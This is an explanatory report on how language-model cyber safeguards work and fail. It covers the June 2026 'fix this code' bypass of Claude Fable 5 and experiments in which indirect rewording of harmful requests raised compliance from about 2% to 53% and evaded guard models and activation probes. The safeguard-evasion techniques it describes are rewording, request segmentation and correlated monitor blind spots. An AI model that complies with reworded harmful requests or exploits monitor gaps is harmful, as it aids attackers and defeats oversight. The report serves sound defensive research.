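# Why ordinary-looking debugging and technical questions can elicit compliance from safeguarded language models

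## How language models are kept from helping attackers

Large language models are programs that answer requests written in ordinary language by generating text, including computer code. Programmers use them every day to find and fix bugs. Attackers can use the models' coding skills to break into software, so the companies that build the most capable models train them to decline harmful requests and run separate filters that can block a request or an answer. Together, these protections are usually called safeguards.

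Safeguards sometimes react more to the wording of a request than to its content. In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws but complied with the instruction "fix this code", which programmers give routinely.

### Bugs, patches and exploits

A bug is any fault in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that lets people do something the program's owner never meant to allow. For example, a public library's website might show each member the books they have borrowed, on a page whose address ends in their member number. If the programmer forgot to make the site check that the person asking for list 1042 is member 1042, a member who mistypes a digit can see a stranger's list. That bug is a vulnerability, but a misspelled book title on the same page is not.

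Debugging is finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Here, a member complains that the wrong list came up, and a programmer follows the request through the code, finds the missing check and adds it. The correction, perhaps two lines long, is a patch. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a script that collects other members' lists.

If hundreds of libraries run the same software, they all need to hear about the flaw. It may then get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2023-6702. Specialists call the entry, and often the flaw itself, "a CVE". Developers routinely patch such flaws in very large numbers. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that the project behind the Linux kernel,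 the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But a patch also shows where the flaw was. Anyone who compares the library software before and after the repair can see which check was missing, and some libraries will not have installed the update yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a test of attacking skill that starts from this kind of information. For each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, a model receives the faulty source code, a short description of the bug and the patch, and has to build an exploit. GPT-6 Astra got the full score, although OpenAI thinks the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

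Much security work is dual-use, meaning that the same answer can serve legitimate and harmful purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common kinds of vulnerability, which could be a defender's routine check or the first step of a break-in. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's help page for users of its coding tool Codex, makes the same point about whole occupations, such as malware analysis and penetration testing (where a company pays someone to attack it and report what they find).

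### The layers a request passes through

Developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection and enforcement as safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for its cybersecurity abilities. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, here harmful and harmless. The table shows a typical arrangement.

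| Layer | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | While the model composes its answer |
| Guard model on the input | The text of the request | Before the answer, or as it begins |
| Guard model on the output | The text of the answer | As the answer appears, or just before the user gets it |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | While the model reads and writes |
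| Account review | Many conversations from one account | Afterwards |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful and to answer the rest. According to Linder and colleagues, a developer usually writes a detailed policy and then trains the model on examples derived from it, some written by people and some synthetic. The finished model has a learned tendency to refuse some requests and answer others, spread over billions of numerical settings, and does not consult the policy itself. Researchers have to find out by experiment what triggers a refusal. This tendency can also differ considerably between models. On OpenAI's tests with adversarial cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Neither figure describes ordinary traffic, since the prompts in such tests are written by people or generated by programs to defeat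 the training.

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a request or an answer and flags or blocks it. It typically produces a score, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. The system can intervene without refusing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its monitors sent suspicious traffic to an older model with weaker cyber skills, so the user still got an answer. In the library case, a guard on the input reads a member's complaint and a page of code, while a guard on the output reads the corrected code. The output guard has an advantage when a bland request produces an alarming answer, but much less of one when the answer is a two-line patch that looks as innocent as the question.

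Activation probes examine a model's internal computations instead of its text. As a model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has extracted from the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish the activations that accompany harmful exchanges from those that accompany harmless ones. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. OpenAI added probes against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, under the name "activation classifiers".

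OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a fuller account of how probes fit with slower checks, though it covers a different use, monitoring OpenAI's own models for unauthorized actions during training and internal use. The probes run on every token the model produces. When a probe flags something, automated investigators that require more computing review the whole sequence of activity, and people review the most serious alerts. OpenAI estimates that all of this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

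Account review is the last layer, and it covers the most material. A user can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, a tactic called request segmentation, and a filter that judges one message at a time may pass every part. A reviewer who reads a month of conversations together is more likely to notice the plan. The review can't undo answers already given, but it can change how the earlier layers treat the account later. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of risky requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. It also loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked, an arrangement called trusted access.

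An attacker has to get past every layer, so OpenAI points out that its published tests of Astra's refusals measure only one of them and that the classifiers make misuse much harder. This argument is sound as long as the layers fail on different requests. If the refusal training, guard models and probes all react to the same alarming words, a request without those words may pass them all, and adding another layer of the same kind will help little.

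### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

A monitor is any guard model or activation probe placed around a model. Researchers describe its performance by its recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags.

A monitor needs both high recall and a very low false-positive rate, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 and misses ten. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Developers therefore pass flagged requests to a slower check. If that check clears 98% of the false alarms, about 200 harmless requests remain flagged instead of nearly 10,000. A developer can raise recall by lowering the score at which the monitor flags a request,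 but this also raises the false-positive rate.

Recall also depends on which harmful requests the testers used. A monitor that catches 90% of requests to "hack" something may catch far fewer requests from a competent attacker who writes like a colleague asking for help, and a single recall figure does not show the difference.

Over-refusal occurs when the model itself refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, the model might refuse to help the library's programmer fix her bug because she called it a vulnerability. OpenAI tests for both over-refusal and harmful compliance, and found Astra better than its predecessors on both. It still warned users before the launch that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks that seem unrelated to security.

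### Disguised purposes and missing ones

A surface cue is a word, phrase or framing that signals bad intent without changing what is asked for. Linder and colleagues show the effect with two prompts that differ only in the preamble. Both ask a model to carry out the same actions on a company's cloud storage, including a search for files that probably hold passwords. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. The security experts who assessed the request thought that defenders would rarely have reason to make it, so the example shows that models can mistakenly comply with a request that is probably harmful, although one pair of prompts cannot show how common this is.

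A prompt that gets through in this way is a jailbreak in the broad sense, which covers any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's system card defines the term more narrowly, as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance", so the writer's aim and the harm in the answer also matter. People can therefore agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it is a jailbreak. "Fix this code" fits the narrower definition poorly because many people type it with no thought of safeguards.

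An attacker can disguise the purpose of a request or state no purpose at all. Suppose someone wants to read a neighbour's library record. If she told the model this, it would probably refuse. She could instead disguise her purpose by claiming to be the library's security tester. Or, if the library software's code is public, she could paste in the relevant part and ask what is wrong with it, without saying why she wants to know.

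A safeguard may be able to detect the false claim. A company that checks identities could find out whether the library employs her, and invented cover stories may resemble one another enough for a classifier to learn their patterns. The bare question contains no lie to detect. The library's own programmer might send the same text, and a monitor that reads only that text has to treat the two women alike. Much of the work on jailbreaks tries to train models to recognize disguised requests, but that training does not obviously help with a request that has no disguise.

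### What the safeguards hold back

How much this matters depends on what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government. According to its *Incident Report* on an earlier evaluation, AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled to learn what they can do and whether attackers could misuse them.

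AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives its latest result, on the hardest simulated network it has built so far. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers planted no deliberate way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost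 $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several of the institute's caveats. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A real company might have noticed something in 15 hours. A router setup error also gave the models an advantage the institute hadn't intended, letting them pass off their connections as internal and skip the outer machines. Unlike most companies' systems, the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, the institute thinks a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. Progress has also been quick, as no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network before April 2026.

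AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged, so they do not show what a member of the public can get from these models. The safeguards account for the difference, and whether they act is determined request by request. The question is whether that depends on what is asked or on how it is asked.

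## The "fix this code" case of June 2026

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused a request from Amazon researchers for a security review but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the US government on June 11. The next day, the government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

Amazon's paper about the test is not public, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Outsiders know about it only from people who read it or spoke to someone who had, and most of those people had a stake in the outcome of the dispute.

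### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that it trusts to use its strongest models for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. This frustrates some users, but fewer harmful requests get through.

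Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible.

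Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards within two days and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's reason for running the test is less clear. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with the company's discussions who said the administration had asked it for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but nobody has made public what they reported.

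Accounts of Friday, June 12 conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline for taking the models down without explaining the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the bypass was too specific to be as dangerous as a broad jailbreak. He made no commitment to withdraw the model.

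At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

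On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a replacement classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Lutnick's second letter, as reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

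### The refusal and the fix

The most detailed public description of the test comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion, which she published in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes there that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

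By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code they had planted vulnerabilities in. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, to "review the code for security issues", and Fable refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, Fable complied. The researchers then turned the models' output into patch-testing scripts in several manual steps.

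Anthropic described the prompt similarly in its June 12 statement, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Nobody seems to have publicly disputed this account of the prompt, although both descriptions rest on one unpublished paper.

If the description is right, Fable's refusal depended on how the researchers phrased the request. They gave Fable the same code each time, and both instructions required much of the same knowledge, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Only the instruction that Fable refused contained the word "security".

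However, the two instructions called for somewhat different answers. A security review lists vulnerabilities, ideally with an explanation of each, while a fix provides corrected code and leaves the reader to work out which changes matter for security and why. Fable's safeguards may have reacted to the kind of answer the researchers wanted as well as to the alarming word. The two cloud-storage prompts that Linder and colleagues compared are a cleaner example because only the preamble differed.

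Anthropic trained Fable to decline dangerous requests and surrounded it with classifiers. It would also help to know which of these safeguards stopped the security review, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has said publicly. Nor have they said how many times the researchers tried each wording, which matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

We can't estimate from this case how often rewording a refused request gets it answered. Researchers would need to write many requests in both original and reworded forms, send each one several times and count the refusals. Amazon's researchers may have done some of this, but nobody has published the numbers.

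### A patch test or an exploit

The accounts differ more over what Fable produced. Moussouris says it wrote scripts for testing patches, and she flatly denies that this was a bypass. In her view, defenders need a model that will fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works.

Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had seen the technique identify a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but did not mention an exploit. On June 30, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited. This is closer to what worried Amazon. According to several people familiar with the company's concerns, cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the concerns centred on Fable's willingness to write "proofs of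 concept", short pieces of code showing that a vulnerability is real.

The same code can be both a patch test and a proof of concept. In the earlier library example, a programmer who has just added the missing check might test it with a script that logs in as one member and requests another member's list. The request fails on the repaired website, but on an unpatched one the same script displays the other member's list. If the scripts in Amazon's report worked like this, Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output, with Moussouris stressing how a defender would use it. They would still differ over who did the work, because Moussouris emphasizes the manual steps and Anthropic attributes the demonstration to the model.

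Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that proofs of concept can serve as a blueprint for an attack and can help security teams understand how to protect their systems. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help. He added that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

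David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, described the episode very differently. In a June 13 post, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

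His argument depends on how much of Mythos the bypass made accessible, and he gave no technical details. He said the post was what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside the government, so he is at best a second-hand source on the test itself. He is better placed to explain how the administration saw the problem.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". The word arguably fits in its broad sense, since Fable refused one wording of the task and complied with another. Moussouris would reply that a request to fix code is legitimate and that the safeguards should not stop it. Anthropic took a position between these two, calling the behaviour a "borderline case". By its account, the researchers had reached nothing dangerous, only something inside the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks requests that it expects to be harmless.

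Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier to block this behaviour, and accepted that it would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. This seems inconsistent with the idea that Fable had worked as intended, although Anthropic was also trying to return the model to the market. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders.

### What Amazon and the Commerce Department have disclosed

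Neither Amazon nor the Commerce Department appears to have published its own account of the test. When asked, an Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details.

In the AWS post *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, announced that Fable would return to Amazon's cloud with stronger guardrails, which Amazon's own testers had helped Anthropic improve. She said the guardrails' most important objective was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research." She did not describe the original finding or say whether Amazon considered it dangerous.

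The Commerce Department's stated reason for its order doesn't help much with the test. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the same risk, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

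Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, at a hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), adding that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

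Officials also had concerns unrelated to the wording of prompts. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier because an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a similar suspicion was part of the reason for the June 12 order. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The severity of the order is therefore not a good measure of how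 serious the bypass was.

Everyone who has publicly described or judged the test has some interest in the dispute. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Witness | How they know about the test | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers carried it out | It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Fable and has governments as customers |
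| Anthropic | It reviewed the report and tested other models | It wanted its best models back on sale and had filed to list its shares |
| Moussouris | She read the report at Anthropic's request | Her company works on vulnerabilities, and she had earlier helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work |
| Sacks | He spoke to people inside and outside government | He advises the administration and had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation |
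| Signatories of the open letter | Most had not read the report | Many work for security companies and use AI models in their jobs |

Amazon had a financial reason to keep quiet about a fault in Fable, so its decision to report one deserves some weight. But the company could have believed the fault was real without believing it justified a recall. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

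### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable that was not available elsewhere. To check this, the company gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of the models it tried, of which there were at least eight, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable.

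These results support only the conclusion that, for the flaws in the report, Fable offered attackers little or nothing they could not get from a model already on the market. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic had run the comparison, or if Anthropic had published the prompts, the number of flaws and the number of attempts.

The tests can't show how much the same phrase would get out of Fable on harder code. A test that every model passes can't show which model is best. Known CVEs are also a poor measure of a model's ability to discover flaws, because the model may have encountered them in its training data. OpenAI had the same concern about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The planted flaws avoid that problem, but Amazon's researchers knew where they were, whereas an attacker searching unfamiliar software would not know whether it contained any.

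Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. On June 14, Stamos and others sent the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included the heads of several security companies, academics, and staff at Google and Nvidia.

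The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but denied that they are uniquely good at it. As they understood it, the research tested whether Fable could recognize insecure code. They argued that any model meant to write secure code needs this ability and that the government should not treat it as offensive. They also said that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi 2.7 could replicate the results, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind. If the government regulated models, they wanted it to use scientific evaluations, make its rules democratically and give companies time to fix problems.

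The letter is good evidence of what people in the profession need from these models. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report because her colleagues signed the letter without reading the report, as Moussouris acknowledged. According to Axios, Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, so the letter's list of equivalent models may come from those conversations rather than from separate tests.

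### The case for the government's concern

The government could accept all of this and still have had reason to worry. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic considers superior to those of nearly every human security expert. Those safeguards had blocked one task, then allowed a closely related one when the researchers used blander words. Even if the first output they let through was harmless, it would be reasonable to ask what else they might allow.

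thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blogger's long attack on the export controls, puts this argument well before rejecting it. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the problem is that the bear was out of its cage. By this reasoning Anthropic's comparison tests are beside the point, since they measure the damage to the flowers.

The prompt's simplicity strengthens the argument. Anthropic had not closed this gap despite thousands of hours of testing before the release, and anyone might type those three words without knowing there was a safeguard to avoid. Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities in other people's software. Officials also say they did not rely on Amazon's word alone. One told Politico that they had run the findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", though the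 government has not published any of the agency's analysis. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he would not take the model offline while his staff looked into the problem.

The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that the prompt got through the part of the barrier that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately designed the barrier to also block requests that fall well short of dangerous. A prompt that gets one of those requests through does not necessarily come any closer to making Fable carry out an attack, and no public evidence shows that this one did. However, Anthropic itself decided which requests count as dangerous, and outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it drew the line in the right place.

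An experiment suggested by thezvi could settle much of the dispute. It would use real software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos has found and exploited, but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it using Fable and the "fix this code" technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable did better, the technique would be giving attackers some of what Anthropic meant to hold back. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the results of such a test.

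## Experiments that change the wording and keep the intent

Amazon's researchers compared two wordings of one task, and the two instructions called for somewhat different answers. Measuring the effect of wording in general requires rewriting many requests, checking that each new version still asks for the same thing, and sending every version to a model several times. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) did this with 647 harmful requests and also tested whether common monitors would flag them. The model answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest wording and 340 in their softest. Every monitor flagged fewer of the soft versions than of the blunt ones.

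### Three wordings of each request

The requests came from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public collections that researchers use to test safeguards. They cover violence, fraud, drugs, harassment, misinformation and a little hacking. Karne wanted three versions of each request that differed only in explicitness, or how directly they state their aim. The blunt version states the aim outright and may mention the victim or the illegality. The direct version names the act in neutral words. The indirect version only implies the aim, but a careful reader can still recognize it.

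One of the three versions in each set was the original request, word for word. Claude Opus 5 rated how explicit the original was and wrote the other two. Then Opus 5 and a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the explicitness of each version from 1 to 10 and checked that it still made the same request. Karne accepted a set only if the average score rose by at least two points at each step and both models agreed that the intent had not changed. Of the accepted sets, 242 needed more than one attempt. Karne also dropped 67 of the 714 requests in the initial pool, including 29, mostly about biology, that Opus 5 refused to rewrite.

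Two people checked a sample of 100 sets without knowing which version was which. One thought that all three versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other thought so in all 100. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets. They had more trouble telling direct from blunt, and put all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33 sets, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between direct and blunt are less reliable.

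Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, which anyone can download and run. Another model judged whether each reply complied, refused, or deflected by engaging with the request without providing anything usable. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied. This standard is strict for Gemma but reasonable, because an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

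Gemma answered 1.9% of the blunt requests, 11% of the direct ones and 53% of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 284 of these, it also refused the direct version and answered only the indirect one. Most of the change therefore came from implying the harmful act instead of naming it. Toning down the vocabulary while still naming the act made much less difference.

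### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Perhaps Gemma was right to answer. Someone who hints at a harmful aim may be asking for something less harmful, in which case a softer response would be appropriate.

Karne tested this by grading the answers against the original request instead of the softer wording that produced them. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests that the model had refused in their original wording but answered in the softer one. Two people also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen a different wording. They judged whether each answer gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they rated, and the other for 194 of 200.

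Results differ when the rewrite makes the request milder. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote 265 refused requests for usable harmful content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Models evidently don't refuse such topics outright, and an explanation differs from the content originally requested. If Karne's rewrites had made the requests milder in this way, the graders should have found mostly harmless explanations.

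These results depend heavily on how researchers count answers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) also studied reworded requests, but counted a reply as an answer whenever it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. An audit of 135 such replies to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in unusual words. Karne's count is less prone to this error because a judge read each reply and two separate graders then looked for harm. Still, nobody tested whether the instructions would work. One of the graders accepts computer code with errors in it, and the human readers were told not to look anything up.

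The objection also keeps some force because the rules for the indirect version allowed a hypothetical question, a fictional setting or an innocent-sounding pretext. A pretext softens the wording, but it also gives a reason for asking, which is sometimes true. The indirect versions were also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones. Karne does not report separate results for requests with a pretext and requests that merely avoid naming the act. That difference matters for "fix this code" because Amazon's researchers don't seem to have given the model a pretext.

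Smaller changes to a request can also affect refusals. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct, such as describing a method while leaving out something readers need to know. The requests come from *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark that keeps each scenario fixed and words the request five ways, from most overt to benign. On average, the models refused 85% of the most overt requests and 33% of the most covert.

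Meguimtsop and Acuna then had a model rewrite some of the requests to change one feature at a time. Spelling out the facts that the user wanted to hide raised the refusal rate from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's personal motive raised it from 55% to 63%. Neither change altered the task. The largest increase, from 52% to 88%, came from asking whether an action was acceptable instead of asking the model to carry it out. But this changed the task, and a model that replies that the action is unacceptable has answered the question. Each comparison used only 32 to 39 requests. The results suggest that stating a bad purpose makes refusal more likely even when little else changes, but that any one such detail has a much smaller effect than Karne's complete rewrites.

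### What the monitors flagged

Before testing a monitor on the harmful requests, Karne set its threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Karne used the same threshold for all three wordings. The next table shows the results for four guard models that read the text of the request.

| Guard model | Flagged when indirect | Flagged when direct | Flagged when blunt |
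|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Averages like these can still make a monitor look more useful than it is, because a flag adds little when the model would refuse the request anyway. Karne measured recall separately for the requests that Gemma refused and the ones it answered. With indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, so its recall was 6.4 times as high on refused requests. The ratio was 2.1 for Qwen3Guard and 1.4 for WildGuard. For gpt-oss-safeguard it was only 1.1, but it rose to 2.0 with direct wording.

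Many harmful requests got past both the model and the guard. Of the 344 requests that flipped, Llama Guard 3 let through 321 in a wording that Gemma answered. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four guards, let through 153.

Differences in severity could explain part of the gap in recall. At any one level, the refused and answered requests are different requests, and Gemma might answer the milder ones while the guards flag the worse ones. Karne checked this by sorting the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall in every category was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can also vary within a category, so it could still explain some of the gap. But it can't explain the flag rates in the table, which are for the same 647 requests in different wordings.

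Lowering the threshold helps, but it causes many false alarms. When Karne let the guards flag 10% of harmless prompts, they still passed more than a third of the flipped requests on average. In a service with a million harmless requests a day, that setting would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

Monitors that read the model's activations did no better. Karne tested two activation probes and Latent Guard, a method that compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. When requests were worded indirectly, the three monitors caught 66% to 71% of those that Gemma refused but only 21% to 24% of those it answered.

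### Why adding monitors helped so little

Karne tested whether a second monitor would catch what the first one missed. To make the test fair, Karne compared combinations at the same total false-positive rate, because two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag more than 1%.

When each monitor kept its own threshold, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 flipped requests, down from 153, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. When Karne held the pairs to a 1% false-positive rate and flagged a request if either monitor flagged it, none of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings helped one pair, which let through 133. All seven monitors together let through 184.

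In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than if their errors were unrelated. For these monitors and this kind of wording, much of the benefit that OpenAI expects from layered safeguards disappeared.

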